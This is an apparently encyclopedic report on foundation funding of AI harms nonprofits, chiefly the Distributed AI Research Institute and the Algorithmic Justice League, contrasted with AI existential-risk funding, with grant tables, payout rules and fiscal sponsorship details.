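# Philanthropic funding of AI harms organizations compared with AI existential-risk funding

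## Two kinds of AI nonprofit and how foundations pay them

Nonprofits that work on the dangers of artificial intelligence fall into two broad groups with different donors. AI harms organizations study or oppose the ways AI harms people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labor exploitation. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) are well-known examples, and most of their money comes from long-established US foundations. Other nonprofits try to lower the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Grants for this purpose are AI existential-risk funding, though the funders usually call it "AI safety". The money comes mainly from fortunes made in technology, above all through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

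One example of work on present harms is a dataset from South Africa. Raesetje Sefala, a fellow at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), used satellite images taken over several years to examine the racial segregation of neighborhoods, according to Code for Science and Society's *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. A typical activity on the existential-risk side is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a new AI model could help someone mount a cyberattack or do hazardous biological research. Cari Tuna, who with her husband Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, said in the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the organization funds such tests.

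Researchers in the two fields, which academics call AI ethics and AI safety, seldom write papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that over 80% of collaborations were within a single field. Co-authorship measures academic ties, so it is evidence of social distance but only indirect evidence of separate funding. The fields overlap more in subject matter, and *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds that both worry about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

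The work of the two kinds of nonprofit overlaps in at least three areas. AI harms organizations run their own evaluations. The Rockefeller Foundation, for example, helped fund AJL's Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty, a platform where individuals and companies could identify and report harms from algorithms. Both groups are also concerned about misuse of AI by states and criminals, and the MacArthur Foundation has awarded $2 million to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, for work on national security and AI. The third area is liability. A law that makes developers pay for the injuries their systems cause would help both a person refused a loan by a faulty program and the victims of a much larger accident. Because of these overlaps, funding totals differ depending on whether grants are sorted by organization or by subject.

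### Endowed foundations

A US private foundation usually begins with one large gift. It invests the gift as an endowment and makes grants from the returns. The Ford Foundation says in *How we make grants* that its endowment is $16 billion, that it accepts no donations, and that its only income is investment returns.

Federal tax law requires a foundation to spend a minimum amount each year. This is known as the 5% payout rule, though the actual minimum is slightly below 5%. In *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, the Council on Foundations gives the example of a foundation whose assets average $1 million over twelve months. The foundation first deducts 1.5% for the cash it needs on hand, which leaves $985,000. Five percent of that is $49,250. It then subtracts the $1,000 it paid in excise tax on its investment income, so it must spend $48,250, or 4.825% of its assets. By the same arithmetic,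 Ford's $16 billion implies a minimum of about $790 million a year before the tax credit. Ford reports that it spends more than the minimum.

Reasonable administrative costs for charitable work count toward the minimum, as do program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases that a foundation makes for a charitable purpose. A foundation has until the end of the following tax year to meet each year's minimum, and it can carry any excess forward for up to five years. If it still falls short, the IRS, the federal tax agency, charges it 30% of the shortfall. The board decides how to split the total among subjects and need not spend any of it on AI, so an AI program competes for money with housing, human rights and whatever else the foundation supports. The Open Society Foundations (2025), for instance, reported spending $1.2 billion in 2024 across all their work worldwide.

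Program officers, who are salaried specialists, choose a foundation's grantees. They look for organizations in their field, help them write proposals and follow their progress through visits and written reports. Ford makes about 1,400 grants a year, and in a typical year fewer than 1% of unsolicited applications succeed. A small nonprofit's income therefore depends heavily on whether a few program officers know it and think well of it. Grants usually last one to three years, although the Open Society Foundations' *Awarded Grants* database lists terms from three months to five years. A nonprofit that relies on such grants is always within a year or two of a renewal. It also needs several funders, because the Open Society Foundations limit their support to 33% of the funding of most organizations they support, to protect the grantees' autonomy.

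Five funders recur on the AI harms side, and their money has different origins:

- Ford's wealth came from the Ford Motor Company. Edsel Ford started the foundation with $25,000 in 1936, and according to the Ford Foundation's *How our endowment works*, Edsel and Henry Ford left it the equivalent of $4 billion when they died.
- John D. MacArthur made a fortune in insurance, through Bankers Life and Casualty, and in real estate. The MacArthur Foundation, in *Our History*, estimates the assets it took over in 1978 at $1 billion.
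- The Rockefeller fortune came from Standard Oil and had reached roughly a billion dollars by 1913, the year of the foundation's charter, as the Rockefeller Archive Center recounts in *Precursors to a New Philanthropy, 1892-1913*.
- George Soros made the money behind the Open Society Foundations in the financial markets and has given them more than $32 billion since 1984.
- The Kapor money comes from software and early internet investments. Mitch Kapor founded Lotus Development Corporation, which sold the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet in the 1980s, according to the Kapor Center's *Mitch Kapor*.

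The Kapor fortune came from technology and funds AI harms organizations. It belongs in a separate category from Big Tech money, which means gifts, sponsorship or contracts from the largest technology companies.

### Grantmakers that spend a living donor's fortune

Ford manages its endowment to last indefinitely. Tuna and Moskovitz intend to give their fortune away, and Tuna told Stanford PACS that they were approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use the money up. Such donors can expand a program quickly when they become convinced it is important, but if they shrink it just as quickly, the grantee has no endowment to fall back on.

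The legal forms also differ, though less cleanly than the contrast suggests. The couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, is an ordinary private foundation, according to its *Governance*, and the payout rule applies to it. But it has no staff, and the people who investigate its grants mostly work at Coefficient Giving, in a limited liability company (LLC), the form that many ordinary businesses take. Open Philanthropy said it chose an LLC because a private foundation could not have let its staff spend as much time on opportunities outside ordinary charity, such as investing in the plant-based meat company Impossible Foods or giving to advocacy groups with a different tax status. A writer in the Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that the form lets wealthy founders avoid much of the regulation that comes with tax exemption and keep more of their affairs private.

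### Types of grant

Core support is money that an organization may spend on anything in its mission, including rent and salaries. MacArthur's 2025 grant to DAIR, which the foundation lists under *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, is core support. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work, usually with a deadline. For example, the research institute Epoch AI reports in *Funders* that Coefficient Giving gave it $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers. A nonprofit with core support can therefore change its plans, while one with the same income from project grants mostly cannot.

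A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project without its own tax-exempt status. Code for Science and Society, a charity that supports open and equitable technology, sponsored DAIR when the institute launched. Sponsors commonly handle payroll and accounting. Almost all charge a percentage of the project's revenue, most often 5% to 10% according to the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*.

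Foundations also give jointly, in two main ways. In a pooled fund, several funders combine their money and a single staff makes the grants. Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations, has a pooled fund at Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which agreed to hire a small staff for it, according to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement at the coalition's launch. In aligned grantmaking, each member makes grants from its own budget and counts them toward the shared total. MacArthur's $1 million grant to the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalists who report on the effects of AI, was an aligned grant. A pooled fund gives applicants a new decision-maker to approach, while each foundation's own program officers still choose its aligned grants.

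### Pledges, awards and payments

Funding figures for AI work mix pledges, awards and payments. Suppose a foundation pledges to spend $20 million on AI over five years. No nonprofit has a claim on that money yet. In March of the first year, the board awards one organization $1.5 million over three years, and by December the foundation has paid it the first $500,000. All three figures correctly describe the foundation in that year, but the pledge is forty times the payment.

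Suppose a foundation awards $1.5 million over three years to an organization that spends $2 million a year. If an analyst counts the whole award in the first year, the foundation appears to cover 75% of the budget that year and nothing in the second, when it makes no new award but pays another $500,000 on schedule. Dividing the award by its three-year term gives $500,000 a year, or 25% of the budget.

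Grants rarely run for a whole number of years. The Ford Foundation's *General Support* grant to DAIR runs for 21 months, and MacArthur's grant of the same year runs for 22. Dividing each award by its length in months and multiplying by twelve gives an annual figure. A grant's approval date can also differ from its start date. Ford approved its grant in April 2025 for a term that had begun in January.

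### What the public records leave out

Most large foundations keep a public grants database. A typical entry gives the grantee's name, the amount, the purpose and the term, which makes it the best single source on an award, but coverage varies. Ford's database shows only active grants, and only after the first payment, according to its *Grants database FAQs*. Older awards are in annual reports and tax returns. According to *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, Coefficient Giving publishes "the vast majority" of its grants, usually within a few months, and withholds a few where publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective. It also combines some similar grants in one entry and includes some contracts, so the number of entries is not the number of grants.

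Tax filings appear later, but it is harder to omit grants from them. A private foundation files Form 990-PF, which lists every grant it paid during the year. One such return, republished by the news organization ProPublica, includes grants from $48,750 for a plan on pretrial detention in Africa down to a $150 matching gift to a yoga charity. The list gives the amount and purpose of each payment but not the terms. Grants awarded but not yet paid go on the balance sheet, under "Grants payable" in the Ford Foundation's 2021 return. A single return does not cover a grantmaker that works through several legal entities. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, its staff recommend grants that are awarded by a public charity, a social welfare organization, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors recommend the grants) and Good Ventures.

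Most grantee nonprofits are public charities, which file the ordinary Form 990 covering their income and spending. A fiscally sponsored project files no separate Form 990. Its sponsor receives the donations in its own name and reports them on its own return, according to guidance from the D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association of the US capital. The IRS doesn't require sponsors to identify themselves as sponsors on the form, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors nonprofits, complains that some grantmakers list the sponsor but not the project. The group has a political interest, but its description of the filing rules agrees with the other two sources.

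The Ford Foundation lists three grants for AJL under other organizations' names: a 2020 grant under YarnLabs, Inc., a 2021 grant under New Venture Fund, and a grant approved in October 2025 under Allied Media Projects. Searching for AJL as the grantee therefore finds none of them, but a full-text search finds all three because Ford names AJL in each grant's description. AJL also once announced that Code for Science and Society would become its sponsor, which adds a fourth name to search for.

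Press releases come out first and contain the largest numbers. The launch announcement for Humanity AI gives a total of $500 million over five years and names ten foundations, but doesn't include how much each will contribute. MacArthur's later release on its aligned grants is more useful because it names eight recipients whose awards add up to the full $10 million, though it doesn't include how long any of the grants will last. Some grantees publish lists of their funders, but Epoch AI's includes only donations of $70,000 or more.

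Combining these records fills some gaps but risks double counting. When a foundation pays into a pooled fund that then makes a grant, the same dollars can appear in the foundation's tax return, the fund's announcements and the accounts of the nonprofit that spends them.

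## The Distributed AI Research Institute's grants

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the text-processing systems that now run chatbots, and Google managers asked her to retract it. Gebru said Google then fired her, while Google said she resigned, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021). Thousands of workers, researchers and academics signed an open letter supporting her.

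Timnit Gebru told the Associated Press that she expected many large technology companies to blacklist her and the rest to be difficult places to work (*Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew*, Fortune, 2022). She also didn't want her future staff to face a university's publishing schedule. She launched DAIR as an independent institute on December 2, 2021, a year to the day after she tweeted that Google had fired her. Its researchers would work with the communities that AI was most likely to harm.

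DAIR's launch release, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), named the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations as funders. The Washington Post's *Google fired its star AI researcher one year ago* (2021) put the total funding at $3.7 million and also named the Rockefeller Foundation. Rockefeller announced its grant the following March in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), with nearly $200,000 going to DAIR and $300,000 to Black in AI, a group Gebru had co-founded to bring more Black people into the field.

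### Awards with known amounts

The eight awards to DAIR with known amounts total about $6.3 million. MacArthur's first two awards (MacArthur Foundation, *Code for Science and Society*) and Ford's second (Ford Foundation, *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*) went to the charity that was then DAIR's fiscal sponsor. The latest award comes from the Humanity AI coalition (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

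The table gives an annual figure for each award whose term is known. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Funder | Date of award | Amount | Term | Per year | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | October 2021 | $1,000,000 | – | – | – |
| MacArthur | 2021 | $1,000,000 | 24 months | $500,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| Rockefeller | Announced March 2022 | Nearly $200,000 | – | – | Code for Science and Society |
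| Ford | August 2023 | $1,100,000 | 24 months | $550,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| MacArthur | 2023 | $450,000 | 11 months | $491,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| Ford | April 2025 | $1,250,000 | 21 months | $714,000 | DAIR |
| MacArthur | 2025 | $800,000 | 22 months | $436,000 | DAIR |
| Humanity AI | May 2026 | $500,000 | – | – | DAIR |
| **Total** | | **About $6.3 million** | | | |

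Ford accounts for $3.35 million of this, or 53%, and MacArthur for $2.25 million, or 36%. In *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages*, MacArthur also puts its total at $2.25 million, but says it has provided the money since 2023. Its awards from 2023 onward come to only $1.25 million, so the total must include the 2021 grant.

DAIR has received more than $6.3 million. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation (RWJF), a large US health funder, also supports the institute. RWJF's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025) cites the racism and bias embedded in algorithms as the reason for its support, but gives no amount. DAIR also takes donations through its website. The table omits two of DAIR's founding funders, Open Society and Kapor.

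### The rest of the launch money

DAIR's *How we are supported* lists a grant from Open Society and a gift from Kapor, but neither it nor the launch announcements give the amounts. A rough estimate for the two together is $1.5 million, which is what remains of the $3.7 million launch total after subtracting $1.0 million each for Ford and MacArthur and $0.2 million for Rockefeller. This assumes that the total counted multi-year awards in full and that nobody else contributed.

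*Corporate Ethics Counterbalance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a lower launch total of $3 million from Ford, MacArthur, Kapor and Open Society. If that is right, the estimate for Kapor and Open Society's combined contribution falls to $1.0 million. Rockefeller's grant accounts for only $200,000 of the $700,000 difference between the two launch totals. Rounding or a late contribution could explain the rest.

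*Code for Science and Society*, an entry on the Capital Research Center's website InfluenceWatch, reports that Open Society has given DAIR's sponsor $1.25 million since 2021. The sponsor hosts many projects, so DAIR may have received only part of that. The entry is also unreliable on MacArthur's 2023 funding for DAIR, which it puts at $1.25 million, while MacArthur's own list shows $450,000.

The higher estimate of $1.5 million brings DAIR's known and inferred funding to about $7.8 million and lowers Ford and MacArthur's combined share from 89% to 72%. The lower share applies mostly to the institute's first years, because Open Society and Kapor gave at the launch and there is no sign of a later grant from either.

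### Five years of support from Ford and MacArthur

Ford and MacArthur together awarded $5.6 million for about five years, from October 2021 to September 2026, or roughly $1.1 million a year. The combined annual figure has been fairly steady, but MacArthur's grants have fallen from $500,000 a year to $436,000, a drop of 13% before inflation, while Ford's have grown. Ford's first grant was worth $500,000 a year if it lasted until the second began in October 2023. The second and third overlapped for nine months in 2025, so they are better counted together, as $2.35 million over three years, or about $783,000 a year.

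At least $4.6 million of the documented money is core support, counting all three MacArthur grants and Ford's last two. Gebru said in the Communications of the ACM interview *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI* that most of the grants were unrestricted and based on the institute's vision. The Rockefeller Foundation gave a smaller sum specifically for the costs of developing the new research center.

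Core support matters to DAIR because some of its work, such as Raesetje Sefala's study of segregation in South Africa, would be hard to pitch to funders as a project. One of Sefala's main innovations was a method for building the dataset, and Gebru told the magazine that work of this kind is very difficult to publish in computer science. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* reported that the study also found that in one region where many poor people lived, most of the land that was vacant in 2011 had become wealthy housing by 2017.

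The institute also hires people for their inside knowledge of a system. Adrienne Williams, a research fellow, used to deliver packages for Amazon, and another team member is a gig worker who organizes other workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A foundation that wanted a fixed list of publications by a certain date might not fund these positions.

More recently, DAIR has helped set up the Huniki Federation, a group of African developers who build translation and speech tools for languages such as Twi, Amharic and isiZulu. One member, Lesan, pays speakers of different Tigrinya dialects for their expertise instead of collecting text from the web. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Lesan's system for Amharic and Tigrinya has outperformed Google's and Microsoft's translation models.

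### From fiscal sponsorship to independence

DAIR began as a sponsored project of Code for Science and Society, which announced on launch day that it would be the institute's organizational home. SiliconANGLE reported that DAIR would later incorporate as a separate nonprofit.

Judging by the recipients in the table, DAIR must have become able to receive grants on its own between August 2023 and April 2025. Ford made its August 2023 grant to the sponsor, but in April 2025 it approved one to DAIR itself, for a term that had begun in January. MacArthur's 2025 grant also went directly to DAIR. The two arrangements overlapped, since Ford's grant through Code for Science and Society ran until September 2025, nine months into the term of the direct one.

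At least $2.75 million of the documented money went through the sponsor. Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, which would be $137,500 to $275,000 on that sum, but the actual rate is not public. In return, a sponsor handles administration. That work is harder than usual for an institute like DAIR, which describes its team as spread across North America, Europe and Africa.

As an independent organization, DAIR keeps the fee a fiscal sponsor would charge but has to do the sponsor's work itself. Its operations lead, Mike Medow, has worked for two sponsors. According to DAIR, he spent 16 years at Allied Media Projects, which sponsors art, media and technology projects, and was then director of finance at Fusion Partnerships in Baltimore.

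Independence should also make DAIR's finances easier to follow, because as a separate charity it has to file its own Form 990.

### Staff and budget

An undated team page, apparently from about 2023, lists 24 people. About 13 are staff or fellows, six are students or interns, and five are outside collaborators and advisers. Several of the 13 also had other jobs. For example, Milagros Miceli led a research group at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, and Asmelash Teka Hadgu was a part-time fellow while running the technology at Lesan.

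Neither DAIR's page on its supporters nor its funders' grant records give an annual budget, but the grants suggest a range. The documented $6.3 million averages $1.26 million a year over five years. Adding $1.5 million for Open Society and Kapor raises the average to $1.56 million. For a staff of 13, that is between $97,000 and $120,000 per person, which has to cover salaries, benefits, travel, computing and payments to outside contributors. These are estimates of income, and DAIR may have spent less and built up a reserve, or spent more with help from RWJF and individual donors.

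By either estimate, DAIR is a small organization. Its average yearly income is slightly more than 0.1% of the $1.2 billion the Open Society Foundations spent in 2024, and about 0.2% of what Ford has to spend in a year. A funding decision that is minor for a foundation of this size can determine whether DAIR keeps half its staff.

### Dependence on renewal

Ford's third grant ended in September 2026, and it is unclear whether Ford has made another. A gap of a few months in the public record would be weak evidence that it hasn't, because Ford can be late to approve grants and to add them to its database.

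MacArthur's current grant runs for 22 months, but the foundation does not give a starting month. If it began in 2025, the grant ends between October 2026 and October 2027. DAIR therefore has to renew with both of its main funders within about a year, and possibly at the same time.

Losing Ford's funding would be much worse for the institute than losing MacArthur's. Ford's third grant was worth $714,000 a year, or 62% of the two foundations' combined annual funding. The $500,000 from Humanity AI would replace Ford's money for about eight months, but that grant is for connecting community-driven researchers and building grassroots knowledge, so it may not be available for general costs.

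Humanity AI also diversifies DAIR's funding less than an unrelated funder would, because Ford, MacArthur and the Kapor Foundation are among its founding partners. About 97% of DAIR's documented money has come from Ford, MacArthur or the coalition. If either foundation lost interest in the subject, both its own grants and its support for the coalition could shrink. Ford alone provided 53% of DAIR's documented funding, or about 43% if the estimated launch gifts are included. Both shares exceed the 33% limit that the Open Society Foundations set for most of their own grantees.

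The history so far favors renewal. Ford and MacArthur have each made three awards to DAIR in five years, and each of Ford's was larger than the one before. Both have mostly let DAIR decide how to use the money, which suggests confidence in Gebru's judgment. But Gebru told Communications of the ACM that DAIR did not know how long its unrestricted grants would continue, and that she wanted the institute to be able to lose any one source of funding without much damage.

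### The consulting plan

Gebru's first answer to this problem was for DAIR to earn money by advising organizations that needed help with ethical AI. She told The Washington Post at the launch that she hoped it could support itself this way. She was as concerned about being free to criticize as she was about income. She pointed out that Big Tech billionaires are now also in "big philanthropy" and that she might antagonize one of them, though she did not mean DAIR's own funders. In an opinion article for The Guardian, which Tech Brew quoted, she added that her colleagues could lose their jobs too if she did.

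The plan seems to have made little progress. When Communications of the ACM later asked whether DAIR would carry out algorithmic audits, which check an automated system for unfair or harmful results, Gebru said it was exploring a few services but had no concrete plans. She thought such work could also help DAIR's research by showing where people were having problems. In its website's FAQ, DAIR responds to what appears to be a request for such services by saying that it doesn't have "the bandwidth" and is working out what it could offer in future. Its funding page mentions only grants, a gift and donations. DAIR may have earned some fees, but there is no sign that they became a substantial part of its income.

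DAIR would have to earn about $700,000 a year from consulting, after expenses, to replace Ford's third grant, and its staff is roughly a dozen people hired to do research. Time spent on clients would also take them away from the work that the foundations fund. Many of the organizations most able to buy advice on AI are technology companies, whose influence DAIR was founded to escape.

DAIR could also depend less on donors by spending less. In *Timnit Gebru*, a 2026 interview in Scientific American, Gebru praised Te Hiku Media, a New Zealand company that works on language revitalization with a small budget. The company built its own computing cluster instead of renting capacity from Google or Amazon, and Gebru said DAIR had tried to adopt some of its practices. Lower spending could make a single grant last longer, but DAIR would still need funding for its researchers' salaries.

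## The Algorithmic Justice League's grants

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), founded in 2016 by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, uses research, art and advocacy to expose the harms of AI. Like DAIR, it depends mainly on the Ford and MacArthur foundations. As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Buolamwini built a mirror to show her the face of the tennis player Serena Williams, but its face-tracking software couldn't detect her until she put on a white mask, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *The Coded Gaze*.

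Two studies that Buolamwini completed in 2018 and 2019 found that commercial systems from companies including Amazon, IBM and Microsoft classified the faces of darker-skinned women less accurately than those of white men. By June 2020 all three companies had said they would stop or pause providing facial recognition to the police. The Rockefeller Foundation counts this among AJL's early successes, but it also funded AJL, and June 2020 was the height of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. The research was probably one of several causes. It also preceded most of the grants, since Ford's first began in May 2019.

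### Awards with known amounts

AJL's awards with known amounts total about $4.67 million, and six of them came from the Ford Foundation. Besides the 2020, 2021 and 2025 grants already mentioned, Ford awarded $212,000 in June 2019. Its records also list a second, smaller grant in August 2020. Ford made the largest of the six, $1.33 million, in August 2023.

The MacArthur Foundation has also made six awards. Its *YarnLabs* entry lists two small ones, and its *Allied Media Projects* entry lists the two most recent. Its *New Venture Fund* entry lists a two-year grant from 2020 without the amount.

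Three other foundations have supported AJL. The Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation, gave $400,000 in 2023. The money came from a new line of grants on technology and society, according to *How Dr. Joy Buolamwini is Working Towards Equitable and Accountable Technology* (Cino, 2023). Democracy Fund, which supports groups that defend democracy, lists $175,000 for AJL in its *Grants Database*. The Rockefeller Foundation confirms a grant for AJL's Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty but doesn't give the amount.

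The table gives an annual figure for awards that last a year or more. A dash marks a detail that is unclear or doesn't apply.

| Funder | Date of award | Amount | Term | Per year | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | 2019 | $45,000 | 6 months | – | YarnLabs |
| Ford Foundation | June 2019 | $212,000 | 12 months | $212,000 | YarnLabs |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2020 | $25,000 | 2 months | – | YarnLabs |
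| Ford Foundation | April 2020 | $121,330 | 12 months | $121,330 | YarnLabs |
| Ford Foundation | August 2020 | $78,670 | 12 months | $78,670 | New Venture Fund |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2020 | – | 24 months | – | New Venture Fund |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2020 | – | – | – | New Venture Fund |
| Ford Foundation | May 2021 | $570,000 | 60 months | $114,000 | New Venture Fund |
| Democracy Fund | 2021 | $175,000 | 18 months | $117,000 | New Venture Fund |
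| MacArthur Foundation | 2023 | $250,000 | 12 months | $250,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| Heising-Simons Foundation | 2023 | $400,000 | – | – | Code for Science and Society |
| Ford Foundation | August 2023 | $1,330,000 | 36 months | $443,000 | Code for Science and Society |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2025 | $250,000 | 6 months | – | Allied Media Projects |
| Ford Foundation | October 2025 | $710,144 | 24 months | $355,000 | Allied Media Projects |
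| MacArthur Foundation | 2026 | $500,000 | 24 months | $250,000 | Allied Media Projects |
| **Total** | | **About $4.67 million** | | | |

Ford accounts for $3.02 million of this, or 65%, and MacArthur for $1.07 million, or 23%. Ford's share would be 60% if the two missing amounts totaled about $370,000. Either way, AJL has relied on Ford more heavily than DAIR, which received 53% of its documented funding from Ford.

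The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation may also have funded AJL, but the evidence is weak. Longterm Wiki's *Algorithmic Justice League*, an entry on a reference site that uses a language model to check its facts, lists both as funders without giving amounts. One of the site's two checks marked this claim as unverifiable. The site puts five foundations' combined support at "at least $1.9M", which is less than Ford alone has given. That figure is the sum of Ford's 2021 and 2023 grants, so the site may have left out every other grant. Mozilla did support AJL's work indirectly. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies AI accountability, spent part of a Mozilla fellowship on AJL's bounty project, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow Profiles*.

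### Ford's support per year

Ford's six grants cover the 100 months from May 2019 to August 2027 and average $363,000 a year, but the annual amount rises substantially over that period. The next table shows the total for each calendar year, with each grant spread evenly over its term.

| Year | Ford support for AJL |
|---|---|
| 2019 (from May) | $141,000 |
| 2020 | $184,000 |
| 2021 | $172,000 |
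| 2022 | $114,000 |
| 2023 | $336,000 |
| 2024 | $557,000 |
| 2025 | $676,000 |
| 2026 | $605,000 |
| 2027 (to August) | $237,000 |

These figures are uncertain because the 2021 grant had a five-year term and Ford may have paid most of it early. If so, AJL had more money in 2022 than the table shows and less in 2024 and 2025.

Three of the grants overlapped between September 2025 and March 2026, when Ford was supporting AJL at an annual rate of $912,000. The two older grants had ended by July 2026, which reduced the rate by 61%, to $355,000. AJL's spending may have fallen less sharply, since it could have spent the older grants early or saved some of the money.

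MacArthur's 2026 grant adds $250,000 a year, so Ford and MacArthur now provide about $605,000 a year in total. The renewal dates are better spaced than those of DAIR's grants. Ford's grant ends in August 2027, and MacArthur's should last into 2028 if it began in 2026.

AJL is not named among the first grantees of Humanity AI, the foundation coalition that gave DAIR $500,000. The coalition has also committed $10 million to an open call for further projects, according to its member Omidyar Network (2026).

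### Four recipients for one organization's money

Four organizations have received money on AJL's behalf:

- YarnLabs, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, received $403,000 in 2019 and 2020.
- New Venture Fund, a large fiscal sponsor in Washington, received $824,000 in 2020 and 2021, plus the MacArthur and Rockefeller grants of unknown size.
- Code for Science and Society, which was also DAIR's sponsor, received $1.98 million in 2023.
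- Allied Media Projects, in Detroit, has received $1.46 million since 2025.

The grants also roughly date AJL's moves between sponsors. AJL left YarnLabs between April and August 2020, joined Code for Science and Society between October 2021 and August 2023, and moved to Allied Media Projects by October 2025. Ford's two 2020 grants have the same description and total exactly $200,000, so Ford probably planned a single award and split it when AJL changed sponsors.

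AJL has no tax return of its own, so its annual budget is hard to pick out from its sponsors' returns. New Venture Fund's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports gross receipts of $664 million for 2024. Ford's whole 2021 grant for AJL, even if paid in a single year, would have been less than 0.1% of a total that size. Allied Media Projects is smaller but has more than 120 projects, according to the MacArthur Foundation.

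Code for Science and Society, which sponsors both AJL and DAIR, combines their money in its accounts. In August 2023 alone, Ford awarded it $1.33 million for AJL and $1.1 million for DAIR.

Changes of sponsor make the accounts even harder to follow. The term of Ford's 2021 grant to New Venture Fund ran until March 2026, more than two and a half years after Ford began funding AJL through Code for Science and Society. That 2023 grant had ten months left when Ford's first grant through Allied Media Projects began. The old sponsor could have kept any unspent money or passed it to the new one. A transfer would appear as income on both organizations' returns and could be counted twice.

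Foundation databases list AJL's awards, but not its spending or its sponsors' fees. AJL, unlike DAIR, still has to pay a sponsor. Sponsors commonly charge 5% to 10%, which would be $233,000 to $467,000 on the documented $4.67 million.

### What the funders paid for

The Ford Foundation describes all six of its grants to AJL as core support. The stated purpose of five is research and raising public and policymaker awareness of AI's risks and harms through "creative science communication projects". The 2019 wording was "technical research", but grants since 2020 omit the word "technical". The 2021 grant's description differs from the other five, mentioning art alongside research and adding the aim of helping the most affected communities challenge bias in predictive and surveillance technology.

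MacArthur's descriptions changed more. In 2019 and 2020 the foundation put academic research on algorithmic bias first, followed by advocacy and art. By 2023 it no longer listed research as a separate area of work. The three areas it listed were storytelling, a tool for reporting harms, and advocacy for better rules and industry practices.

The wording is limited evidence of what the program officers wanted, because much of it seems to be AJL's. MacArthur, the Heising-Simons Foundation and AJL's joint announcement with Code for Science and Society all use nearly the same sentence about raising public awareness, equipping advocates and galvanizing researchers. The grant terms are better evidence. About $4.42 million, or 95% of the documented money, is core or flexible support, so the foundations mostly trusted AJL to choose its own work.

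The true share may be higher. Democracy Fund classifies its $175,000 as a project grant, but it uses the same label for other organizations with fiscal sponsors, and the only project it names is AJL itself.

The few restricted grants paid for research and publicity. MacArthur gave $45,000 in 2019 for a study and white paper on how to build image datasets of people, and $25,000 in 2020 to help AJL's team attend the Sundance Film Festival for the premiere of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about AJL's work.

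A dispute in Brooklyn is an example of what public awareness can achieve. Tenants of the rent-stabilized Atlantic Plaza Towers were already protesting their landlord's plan to replace key fobs with facial recognition, citing Buolamwini's finding that some facial analysis software misclassified Black women 35% of the time, compared with 1% for white men. Buolamwini drew attention to their case when she testified before Congress in May 2019, and the landlord dropped the plan six months later, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. The tenants had organized the protest themselves, and AJL contributed evidence and a national audience.

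Rockefeller's grant funded something closer to a public service. The idea came from a meeting between Buolamwini and Camille François, a researcher on technology and human rights, at the foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. They wanted to adapt the "bug bounty", which rewards hackers for reporting security flaws, to cover harms from algorithms. AJL later renamed the project Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms, or CRASH. The Algorithmic Justice League's *CRASH Project* describes plans to test ways of sending each report to someone who could help, such as a journalist, a lawyer or a community organizer. MacArthur later described a harms-reporting tool with much the same purpose, so flexible grants may have sustained work that began with a restricted one.

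### Other income

In 2024 Buolamwini won a digital civil rights award from the NAACP and the Archewell Foundation, the charity of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. The Archewell Foundation's *2024 NAACP* (2024) announcement says that she would receive a $100,000 grant to advance her work, and the Algorithmic Justice League's *Dr. Joy Wins The 2024 NAACP* (2024) also presents her as the recipient. The table's total excludes this money because it may not have passed through AJL's accounts.

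AJL also partnered with Olay, a skincare brand owned by Procter & Gamble, on a campaign called #DecodetheBias. The campaign included national television and print advertisements featuring Buolamwini, as AdExchanger's *Olay Launches Campaign To Elevate Diverse Female Coders And Fight Algorithmic Bias* reported. Olay pledged to send more than 1,000 girls to coding camps in 2022, according to Cosmetics Business' *Olay joins Algorithmic Justice League to fight racial bias in beauty AI*.

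As part of the campaign, Olay opened its Olay Skin Advisor, which recommends skincare products based on a selfie, to an audit. O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), AJL's audit partner, examined the tool with advice from Buolamwini. They found that it was less accurate for the youngest and oldest users and slightly less accurate for people with darker skin, according to Olay's *03 Steps to #DecodeTheBias*. Olay said it had begun adding more varied images to its data.

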